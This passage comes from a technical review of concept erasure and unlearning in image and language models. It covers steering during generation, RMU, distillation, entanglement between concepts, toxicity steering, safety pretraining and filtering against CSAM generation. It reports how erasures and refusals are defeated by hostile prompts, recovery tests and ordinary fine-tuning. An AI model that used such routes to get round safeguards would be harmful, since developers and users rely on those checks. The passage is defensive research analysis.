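### Steering only while the picture is being made

A developer can also leave the weights alone and make the subtraction each time someone generates a picture. In Safe Latent Diffusion, as Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe it, the program corrects the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ at every step:

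$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}} = \hat\epsilon - \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e_h) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e_\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the unwanted concept, and $\gamma$ is zero unless the picture is heading towards it. Kil and colleagues object that a single direction is too crude for a concept as broad as "sexual content", because a weak correction leaves the content in and a strong one spoils the rest of the picture. Their method splits the concept into parts such as "naked body", finds the region where each part is forming, and steers only that region towards a paired alternative such as "clothed person". They also found that commonly used classifiers often label meaningless noise as safe, so a method that ruins pictures can score well.

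This method is suppression in the terms used here, though its designers call it erasure. Kumar and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model without the added code gets the original behaviour back. The method therefore helps only developers who keep control of the service.

### Unlearning in language models

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a typical method for language models. The developer collects some text on the subject to forget, $x_f$, and some ordinary text to retain, $x_r$. As the model processes a text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU fine-tunes the model to reduce a sum of two errors, which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe in words and which one can write as

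$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lVert h_\theta(x_f) - u \rVert^2 + \lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer, $u$ for a random direction and $\theta_0$ for the original weights. The first error shrinks as text about the forbidden subject produces meaningless activations, which leave the later layers little to work with. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were. A model can satisfy both conditions while most of what it learned about the subject is still in its weights.

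Other methods work on the model's answers. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited several of these methods by asking about well-known people and scoring each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it contained. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 0.79 before unlearning. They trained one copy to reply "I don't know" to questions about the chosen people, and its score fell to 0.46. Changes to the prompt alone brought it back to 0.81. They trained another copy to make the true text less likely. Its score fell to 0.27, and no audit raised it above 0.54. After a third method, the score was 0.87, so by this measure the method had removed nothing.

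### Has the knowledge gone, or only the route to it?

Diffusion models draw something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters. If an altered model draws a beach when someone asks for a dog, that may only mean that the word "dog" has stopped working. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call this avoidance, meaning that the method has cut the link between the prompt and the model's knowledge of dogs without removing that knowledge. The alternative is destruction, in which the prompt still guides the model towards dogs but the model can no longer produce one, so it draws something similar instead.

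If a method has destroyed the model's knowledge of a concept, no method of recovering the concept should work, and the model should tend to produce the same substitute each time. If it has only cut the route to that knowledge, the substitutes should vary and the concept should come back by other routes. Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran several independent tests for these signs. The table gives results for ordinary prompts and for one of the recovery tests. The last column shows how often a classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the model was meant to keep.

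| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, recovery test | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, while STEREO repeatedly searches for prompts that still produce the concept and erases it again. All five methods appear to succeed on ordinary prompts, but they differ on the recovery test. The methods that best resist recovery do the most harm to other concepts, for reasons the next section explains. Even these methods did not pass every test. On another test, the concept came back in 21% of cases with STEREO, so a developer who runs only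 one kind of test may draw the wrong conclusion.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, found an even wider gap. They used STEREO to erase the singer Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure fully withstood ordinary prompts and six kinds of hostile text input. But in a test that used no text, a face-recognition program identified her in 94% of the pictures.

Their own method trains on pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, such as a Van Gogh-style scene and a realistic version of it. It teaches the model to turn a noisy copy of the first into the second, both with the caption and with an empty prompt. Training took 14.2 minutes on one chip, and picture quality hardly fell. For Van Gogh, the test without text then recovered nothing. It recovered the style in 66% of cases after training with captions only, and in 2% after training with empty prompts only.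 This is good evidence that methods built around the concept's name leave the visual ability in place, and that training with a different target can suppress it. However, the evidence covers only one artist, one celebrity and nudity, and none of the seven attacks changes the released weights.

### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

People who download an image model often fine-tune it for their own purposes, such as drawing their dog. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this weakens an earlier erasure. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned each altered model on a few pictures of a dog, and asked for the erased concept with ordinary prompts. The table shows how often the concept appeared before and after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a common method for teaching a model a new subject.

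| Method | Guns | Nudity | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 12% → 14% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

Co-Erasing defines the concept with pictures as well as text, and ResAlign is designed to account for later fine-tuning. SHACE is Li and colleagues' new method. The changes were often larger under prompts designed to defeat the erasure. For nudity, the success rate of these prompts rose from 12% to 77% against Co-Erasing and from 14% to 26% against SHACE.

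The rates for guns and Van Gogh are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so the difference between SHACE and ResAlign on guns after fine-tuning is probably a single picture. The nudity detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures, so a picture of a clothed person in sandals could raise the rate. In most comparisons, the erased concept became more common after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning was unrelated to it. One exception was a set of hostile prompts for guns, which succeeded against Erased Stable Diffusion 47% of the time before fine-tuning and 24% afterwards.

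Li and colleagues explain this by the behaviour of attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that do similar calculations in parallel with different weights. They fine-tuned the unerased model on several everyday subjects and recorded how each head's output changed. Some heads, which they call stable, barely changed in either the direction or the strength of their output. When they fine-tuned models that had already undergone erasure, the stable heads' outputs ended up closer to those of the original model than other heads' outputs did. They suggest that fine-tuning tends to preserve and reuse the stable heads' original functions, so an erasure that relies on changing these heads is easily undone.

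SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads while it erases the concept, which forces the changes into other weights. Its target is otherwise similar to that of Erased Stable Diffusion, with pictures of the concept added. The protection also held for other subjects and for two fine-tuning methods that Li and colleagues had not used to choose the heads. In each case, guns appeared in 4% of pictures afterwards.

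The remedy seems to work better than the explanation. Li and colleagues repeated the gun experiment with different heads frozen, and measured the success of hostile prompts before and after fine-tuning:

| Heads frozen during erasure | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 44% | 40 points |
| 30 most stable | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| 30 at random | 34% | 42% | 8 points |
| 30 least stable | 28% | 38% | 10 points |

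Freezing any 30 heads prevented most of the rise. Choosing the stable ones mainly made the initial erasure stronger. On ordinary prompts, freezing random heads or the least stable ones gave slightly better results after fine-tuning (4%) than freezing the stable ones (6%). If recovery came mainly from the stable heads, freezing the least stable ones should have helped far less.

None of this protects against someone who deliberately trains the concept back in. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no erasure of this kind, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against that. In 2023, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights, and that it made the weights safe to distribute, but that claim has turned out to be wrong.

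### Copying the altered model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues looked for a way to remove the hidden knowledge. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster, a difference that comparing their outputs beforehand would not have revealed.

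A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire abilities that those outputs never show. A developer can therefore apply an unlearning method that takes little compute, such as RMU, then distil the result into a new model.

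Full distillation means training a whole model again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing, then repair it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ is its scale. The important setting is $\alpha$, which runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). More damage takes longer to repair but makes the forgotten subject harder to relearn. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

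The saving applies only to a developer who has already trained a model and would otherwise retrain it, since one who filters the data before training trains only once. The saving on labels may also matter less than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues needed so little computation to filter their data. Distillation looks best when a developer already planned to do it, as many do to make a smaller and cheaper model, because unlearning first then adds little to the total cost.

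The close match with filtering also comes from small models and cleanly separable subjects (Korean, and multiplication and division). Lee and colleagues then tried Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Their method again slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge by 4.88%, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. Testing this would take a large developer's resources, and no one has done it yet.

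### Where erasure is worth using

Erasure suits a closed service that has to respond quickly. If an artist complains, the developer can stop most prompts containing her name from producing her style the same day, and users cannot restore the style by fine-tuning the model unless the developer lets them. A 2% failure rate still means about 20 pictures in her style for every thousand requests, but an output filter can catch some of those.

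A developer who releases a model's weights has to expect some users to retrain it deliberately to recover the concept and others to customise it for harmless purposes. Li and colleagues show that harmless customisation alone can weaken an erasure. Publishing an altered model still stops casual requests and takes very few resources, but it is a poor choice as the only safeguard when the developer could not tolerate the concept's return. In those cases, filtering the data before training remains the stronger method. If the model already exists, the most promising substitute is distillation after unlearning.

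## Why does erasing one concept damage others?

An image model uses much of the same internal computation to draw horses and donkeys, so an edit that stops it from drawing horses, whatever the prompt, tends to make it draw donkeys worse too. This overlap between concepts is called entanglement. Wang and colleagues measured it, derived a lower limit on the damage it causes, and compared thirteen erasure methods.

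### Measuring the overlap

When Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes a prompt, each cross-attention layer produces activations, which one can average into a single list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Wang and colleagues recorded these points at one layer, halfway through making the picture. The points from all prompts that produce concept $c$ form its region, $R_c$. They thicken each region to include everything within a distance $\rho$ of it, written $R_c^{(\rho)}$, and define the entanglement coefficient as

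$$\kappa(c) = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_c^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c' \neq c} R_{c'}^{(\rho)}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

where vol means volume. In words, $\kappa$ is the share of the concept's region that also belongs to at least one other concept. It is 0 for a concept that stands alone and 1 for one that lies entirely inside others.

Calculating volumes in so many dimensions is impractical, so they estimated $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. They counted a target's point as covered if it lay at least as close to some neighbour's point as the target's own points typically lie to each other, and took the share of covered points as the estimate. The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The number of neighbours matters little. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse's points, adding ponies brings this to 81%, and five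 more neighbours add nothing. Each of the castle's six neighbours, such as palaces and fortresses, covers only 5–12% of its points.

### The lower bound

Let $\gamma$ be a ceiling on damage, meaning that the erasure moves the activations for prompts about other concepts by no more than $\gamma$ on average. Wang and colleagues show that

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

As before, $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the altered model still draws the target. $L$ is a constant such that moving an activation by a distance $d$ changes the chance that the picture shows the concept by at most $L \times d$.

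If a prompt always produced a dog, erasing dogs has to lower the chance of a dog from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$. Moving the activation by one unit can lower that chance by at most $L$, so the activation has to move at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The same holds throughout the dog's region. A share $\kappa$ of that region also belongs to puppies, labradors and other neighbours, so their activations there move too.

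The largest $L$ that Wang and colleagues observed was 0.174. With that value and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, activations in the target's region must move at least 5.5 units, so the minimum average damage is 4.9 for dog and 1.5 for castle. The minimum for dog is about 3.3 times the minimum for castle ($0.89/0.27$) whenever $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same for both. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can achieve both perfect erasure and zero damage.

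The theorem explicitly assumes that $L$ exists, so that a tiny movement never flips a picture from dog to no dog. Hundreds of prompt pairs were consistent with this, but only in the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the altered one. The theorem also assumes that a successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. Six methods for erasing horses all moved the horse activations, by 6 to 16 units on average.

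The full proof adds a third assumption that is harder to accept, which is that a random prompt about another concept lands in the shared area with a probability of at least $\kappa$. But $\kappa$ is a share of the dog's region, not of the prompts about other concepts. A model covers thousands of concepts, and a prompt about a teapot will almost never land in the dog's region, so the minimum damage averaged over all concepts could be far smaller than the formula gives. The bound makes more sense for close neighbours, but even there it assumes that an edit moves nearby activations by similar amounts, which a more selective method might avoid. The argument explains well why damage happens, but it does not prove that future methods will face the same limit.

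### Dogs and castles

STEREO, which erases the concept in repeated rounds, is the harshest of the thirteen methods. When it erased dogs, the activations for neighbouring concepts moved 257.0 units on average, against 75.9 when it erased castles. The ratio is 3.4, very close to the predicted 3.3. The match is partly luck, because Wang and colleagues measured this movement at a different layer from the one that gave the $\kappa$ estimates of 0.89 and 0.27. At the layer where they measured movement, their estimates of $\kappa$ are 0.76 and 0.39, which would predict a ratio of only 1.9. For the four other methods they measured this way, the ratio ran from 1.7 to 2.6. Erasing dogs therefore disturbs neighbouring concepts more than erasing castles does, but the exact factor is uncertain.

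Because users notice changes in pictures rather than in activations, Wang and colleagues also measured neighbour preservation, which is how often a classifier recognises neighbouring concepts after the erasure, as a percentage of how often it did before. With STEREO this was 31.96% for castle, 27.60% for cat, 14.71% for horse, 13.75% for bear and 1.81% for dog, exactly in order of $\kappa$. The loss is about 1.4 times as large for dog as for castle (98% against 68%). The bound does not predict this ratio, since recognition cannot fall by more than 100% however far the activations move.

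Entanglement explains little of the damage STEREO did to palaces and fortresses. SEOT, a gentler method that adjusts the numbers representing the prompt, stopped 98% of prompts that named a castle and kept 98% of the neighbouring concepts. The ordering is also weaker for gentler methods. Erased Stable Diffusion kept 94% of the dog's neighbours and only 58% of the bear's, though it also erased bears more thoroughly.

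### Thirteen methods compared

For each target, Wang and colleagues generated pictures from prompts that named it, its neighbours, or unrelated things such as a cactus. They also wrote indirect prompts, using words that often appear with the target in captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for a horse. The table gives averages over the five targets for six of the methods.

| Method | Named prompts that no longer show the target | Indirect prompts that still show it | Neighbours kept |
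|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

(STEREO's 98.5% is the average of its five separate results; the paper's summary gives 99.8%.)

None of the thirteen methods averaged more than 90% on named prompts while keeping more than 80% of neighbours. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, averaging 94.2% on named prompts and keeping 76.4% of neighbours. The only individual targets for which Wang and colleagues report a method passing both thresholds are castle and snake, and snake has a $\kappa$ of 0.37.

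The damage also depends heavily on the method. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against hostile prompts, was as effective as STEREO at erasing named targets and preserved four times as many neighbouring concepts, but it blocked fewer indirect prompts. A developer who tried only STEREO would blame entanglement for damage that AdvUnlearn avoids.

Erasing a concept also damages its neighbours in newer models. On FLUX, Erased Stable Diffusion kept only 36–41% of neighbouring concepts after erasing dogs, cats or castles, but 95–99% of unrelated ones. The neighbours of castles survived hardly better than those of dogs, and Wang and colleagues could not obtain a usable estimate of $\kappa$ for that type of model.

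### How far the damage spreads

In most of these tests, erasure mainly harmed concepts close to the target. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for 25 kinds of object in five groups. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, damaged other breeds but mostly spared vehicles and buildings. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time. They got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first.

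In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found much wider harm. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and generated four pictures from each. The original model drew about 92% of the concepts that erasure was meant to preserve. After erasure, this fell to between 53% and 67%, depending on which of six methods was used. Concepts close to the target were damaged most, but the average covers everything outside the target, so distant concepts must have been damaged too.

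Wang and colleagues found that Unified Concept Editing left 99% of unrelated concepts intact, but Saha and colleagues found that it preserved only about 67% of the concepts meant to be kept. Saha and colleagues' more complicated prompts may explain some of the gap, since an altered model might still generate "a chair" but fail on "a small red metallic chair". Until someone runs both sets of prompts on the same altered models, a developer should not assume that unrelated concepts will be unaffected.

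Saha and colleagues also found damage that a simple check for objects would miss. After they erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The model applied an adjective meant for the erased object to the other one in about 36% of pictures before erasure and 52–62% afterwards. Yet the erasures were often too narrow. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for particular vehicles such as cars still produced a vehicle more than 90% of the time, whichever method they used.

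*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) extends the evidence to art with EraseBench, an early benchmark of over 100 concepts, including look-alikes, artists with similar styles, and pairs such as lock and key. It tested five methods. Recognition of objects similar to the target fell from 85.0% to between 64.3% and 82.7%, depending on the method. For similar artists, it fell from 69.0% to between 22.8% and 61.0%. Erasing Degas, for example, visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. Eleven people compared pictures of concepts that were meant to survive and generally preferred those from the original model.

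### Methods that try to limit the damage

Giving the erasure method a list of related concepts to protect can reduce the damage, but it can also weaken the erasure. Amara and colleagues tried this while erasing cats, adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list one at a time. Images of the protected animals improved, though not to their original quality, and the model gradually began generating cats again.

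Another option is to choose a better replacement for the erased concept. Many methods make the erased name produce whatever an empty prompt would. Bui and colleagues found that a closely related concept works better, such as making "English springer" produce a Clumber spaniel. A synonym is a poor choice because it leaves the concept in place. Their method searches for a suitable replacement automatically. In a test with ten kinds of object, they erased five at a time and generated pictures of the other five. A classifier listed the right object among its top five guesses for 95.6% of these pictures, compared with 97.6% for the original model and 79.9% for the best rival method. Their method erased objects about as well as its rivals did. But the ten kinds were easy to tell apart, so the test included few of the close neighbours that make erasure hard.

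CARE, which Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) describe in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, instead changes what the program subtracts. An earlier method, AdaVD, takes each word's value in the cross-attention layers (its contribution to the picture) and subtracts everything that lies along the target's direction, $t$. For Snoopy, $t$ includes features of cartoons in general, so CARE replaces it with

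$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^{T}B + \lambda I\right)^{-1} t$$

The rows of $B$ are the values for the $M$ concepts to protect (normally six), $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a setting the developer chooses. When $\lambda$ is very large, $d$ points the same way as $t$ and CARE does what AdaVD does. Lowering $\lambda$ shrinks the parts of $t$ that the protected concepts share, so the program subtracts less of them.

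Upman and colleagues measured erasure by CLIP score, which reflects how closely the pictures match the target's name, and damage to other concepts by FID. Lower is better for both. When they erased Snoopy with their method, CARE, his CLIP score fell from 28.5 to 19.4, compared with 20.3 under AdaVD. The FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.4 with CARE, 5.7 with AdaVD and 118 with MACE, an older method that fine-tunes the model. CARE also did better than AdaVD on most of the artists and celebrities they tested.

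The trade-off between erasing one concept and preserving others remained. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's CLIP score fell only to 22.6, while AdaVD reduced it to 19.9. When they erased Melania Trump, pictures of Anne Hathaway came out slightly worse than with AdaVD. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, other faces barely changed, but Bruce Lee's face, which they were trying to erase, barely changed either. Protecting people similar to him also weakened the erasure, much as protecting tigers had made the erased cats reappear.

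CARE's main results do not include indirect prompts, which tend to make gently modified models produce the suppressed concept anyway. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, CARE works only during image generation, so it cannot protect published weights. For a closed service, it is a promising way to suppress a character or a style with less damage to other concepts.

### What to measure before choosing removal

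Most of this evidence concerns everyday objects, and Wang and colleagues did not test styles, real people or harmful content. Amara and colleagues provide direct evidence that erasing one artist's style damages others. Upman and colleagues' comparison suggests that when older methods erase one celebrity, they considerably change pictures of others, though the CLIP scores of those pictures mostly held steady, so they may still have been recognisable.

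The evidence on nudity is thinner. Bui and colleagues found that erasing it barely affected the 25 kinds of object they tested, none of which was a person. EraseBench tests whether a model can still generate the Venus de Milo after nudity is erased, but its main results report only a combined score for nudity, guns, bikinis and fights. Because a naked body has a lot in common with a clothed one, it is reasonable to expect that erasing nudity would damage ordinary pictures of people, but this is an inference.

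A developer can estimate $\kappa$ before changing the model, using 50 prompts for the target and 50 for each likely neighbour. The estimate helps rank targets, but a single value is unreliable. The castle's $\kappa$ of 0.27 rises to 0.77 at an earlier step of image generation, and to 0.72 on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. The list of neighbours should also include concepts that legitimate users need, even if their activations are not close to the target's.

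The developer should then try several erasure methods, each on a separate copy of the model, and test every copy with prompts that name the concept, refer to it indirectly, ask for neighbouring concepts, or ask for unrelated ones. Some prompts should combine several objects and adjectives. Each important neighbouring concept needs its own score, because an average can hide the complete loss of one of them. It helps to decide beforehand how much of the erased concept may still appear and how much damage to other concepts is acceptable. If no method meets both limits, the developer can narrow the target, accept more damage, or leave the ability in the model and suppress it.

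## Which kinds of content can be removed at all?

Horses are a convenient concept to remove from an image model because the model learns to draw them mainly from pictures of horses. Much of what developers want to keep out of a model's outputs depends less on one kind of training data. A chatbot can build an insult from words it learned in recipes and match reports, so it may still be able to insult people even if developers delete insults from its training data.

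Whether developers can remove content from a model depends largely on how the model acquires it. Precise knowledge, such as the melting point of a rare compound, comes from the few documents that state it. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive or going along with a swindler's request, and doesn't depend on any particular fact. A combination is something the model assembles from parts it learned separately. For example, an image model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on horseback.

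The biology experiments in *Deep Ignorance* are the best evidence that filtering can remove precise knowledge. But two teams found in 2025 that filtering to remove propensities could make a model harder to control.

### Adding abuse on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained a series of language models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. Models trained on more 4chan posts generated more toxic text, at least up to a share of 20%.

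The researchers then tried steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a chosen direction while it writes. This works best if toxicity has a direction largely to itself. Li and colleagues write the direction of feature $i$ as $v_i$, with length 1, and define the feature's entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another one or points exactly opposite to it. If the direction for abuse nearly coincided with the one for slang, steering a model away from abuse would also make it stop using slang. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples. They reasoned that abuse might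 be similarly entangled with other features in a model trained on clean text.

The table shows how steering affected a model trained on clean text and one trained with 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary text, where a rise means steering has damaged the model's general ability.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
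|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the 4chan model's ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's, at almost the same loss. The advantage is less general than the paper's title suggests. On Real Toxicity Prompts, medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave nearly the same toxicity and loss. Further training also gave mixed results. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered the ToxiGen score to 27.5 for the 4chan model and 38.9 for the clean one, but after fine-tuning on good answers alone, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3.

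Li and colleagues also tried 200 prompts designed to make the models produce harmful text. Without steering, the prompts succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% (92 prompts) and 38.5% (77 prompts). That difference between the models could be due to chance, and strong steering had also damaged the 4chan model more.

The benefit was greatest when 10% of the text was abusive, and it shrank at higher shares. A developer who skipped the toxicity filter would probably end up with a much smaller share, so the experiment is better evidence about adding abusive text than about leaving it in.

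### Filtering for safety alone

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. Every model then received similar fine-tuning, which included some refusal training. After this, hardly any of them complied with harmful requests, whichever selection they were pretrained on.

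The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on school mathematics problems. This training weakened the refusals, even though the problems had nothing to do with safety.

| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With milder harmful text, rewritten | 33.6% |
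| With refusals based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons | 20.0% |

Each of the last three rows adds to the one before. Maini and colleagues say the figure rose to 43.8% because a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. A rise of five percentage points is modest, though, and their filter was very broad. It removed everything that scored 1 or more, including a good deal of factual material on painful subjects.

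The rewriting seems more important than the rise. One web page in the collection offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with little comment. The researchers had a language model turn it into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why people did it. The history stays in the training data, but accompanied by a judgement. They turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. The researchers also tried inserting a warning marker into harmful training text and steering the model's output away from passages where the marker became likely. With this addition, the success rate fell to 8.4%.

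### Willing but ignorant

O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtering worked well for biology, but it seemed to fail here. Their own tests confirmed that filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* did not consistently withstand fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate, without having tested it, that a model can be rude or try to help with a crime without any specific knowledge, and so may need to have seen examples of such behaviour in training to avoid it. They suggest that scientific facts differ because they are exact and appear in only a small part of the training data. A model that was never trained on these facts cannot supply them, even if it complies with the request.

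Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. *Safety Pretraining* measures whether the model complies with harmful requests, while *Deep Ignorance* mainly tests whether the model knows the right answer. If a filtered model responded to a request for dangerous instructions with a confident but wrong answer, the first test would count it as a safety failure and the second as a success. Filtering can leave a model willing to help but without the knowledge to do so. This makes the model safer when the harm depends on accurate information, but it doesn't help with harassment, because a model only has to be willing to produce it.

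A developer would still prefer a refusal to a confident but nonsensical answer. Rathi and Radford found that hiding medical tokens made a model better at learning to refuse medical questions, perhaps because it only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They tested this explanation with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes separated medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But in filtered models, the probes could not reliably distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

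Rathi and Radford point out that a model can't recognize abuse from unfamiliar words. A model trained on clean text has seen nearly all the words in an abusive message, but in other settings, so it has to judge how someone is using them.

Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer cannot give a filtered model separate rules for different parts of the missing subject. For example, a service might want its chatbot to decline questions about drug doses but tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance. If all medical language is equally unfamiliar to the model, it could have trouble doing both. The benefit depends on how the filter works. A model filtered by masking instead of hiding refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

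These experiments suggest that a model can refuse requests about a subject it wasn't trained on, but only if it has some way to recognise them. Leaving a technical subject out of the training data makes its vocabulary unfamiliar, which the model can use to recognise requests about it, whereas leaving out abuse or manipulation removes a way to recognise those requests. This is the best explanation of the results so far, but the three teams used different models, data and tests. None of them ran a direct test, which would filter a body of facts from one model's training data and a propensity from the training data of an otherwise identical model.

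Even for precise knowledge, a developer may want more than refusal. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that removing dangerous knowledge can create blind spots. A programming assistant that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may be unable to notice or avoid them, and so might start writing insecure code. They give no experiment to support this, but it is plausible wherever people use the same facts for attack and defence.

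Some developers both filter the pretraining data and train the model for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer filtered out harmful and sexual content before pretraining. The developer then trained one copy of the pretrained model on safety principles and another for general ability, and combined the two by distillation. Using both filtering and safety training makes sense if the filter mainly removes facts and leaves enough material for the safety training to build on.

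### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

Combinations of concepts cause a different problem, because the training data may contain no example of what the developer wants to prevent. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has lost its knowledge of a particular computer attack could reconstruct the attack from ordinary programming concepts. A filter that screens training data for attacks would keep a programming textbook that teaches those concepts.

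Child sexual abuse material combines a person under 18 with sexually explicit conduct. An image model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might combine the two to produce such material, even if its training data contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping depictions of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

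Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether such filtering works. They could not lawfully or ethically generate such material, so they used a harmless stand-in, images of children wearing glasses. They tried to filter children out of the training data but left glasses in, just as a developer following the recommendation might remove children and leave adult nudity.

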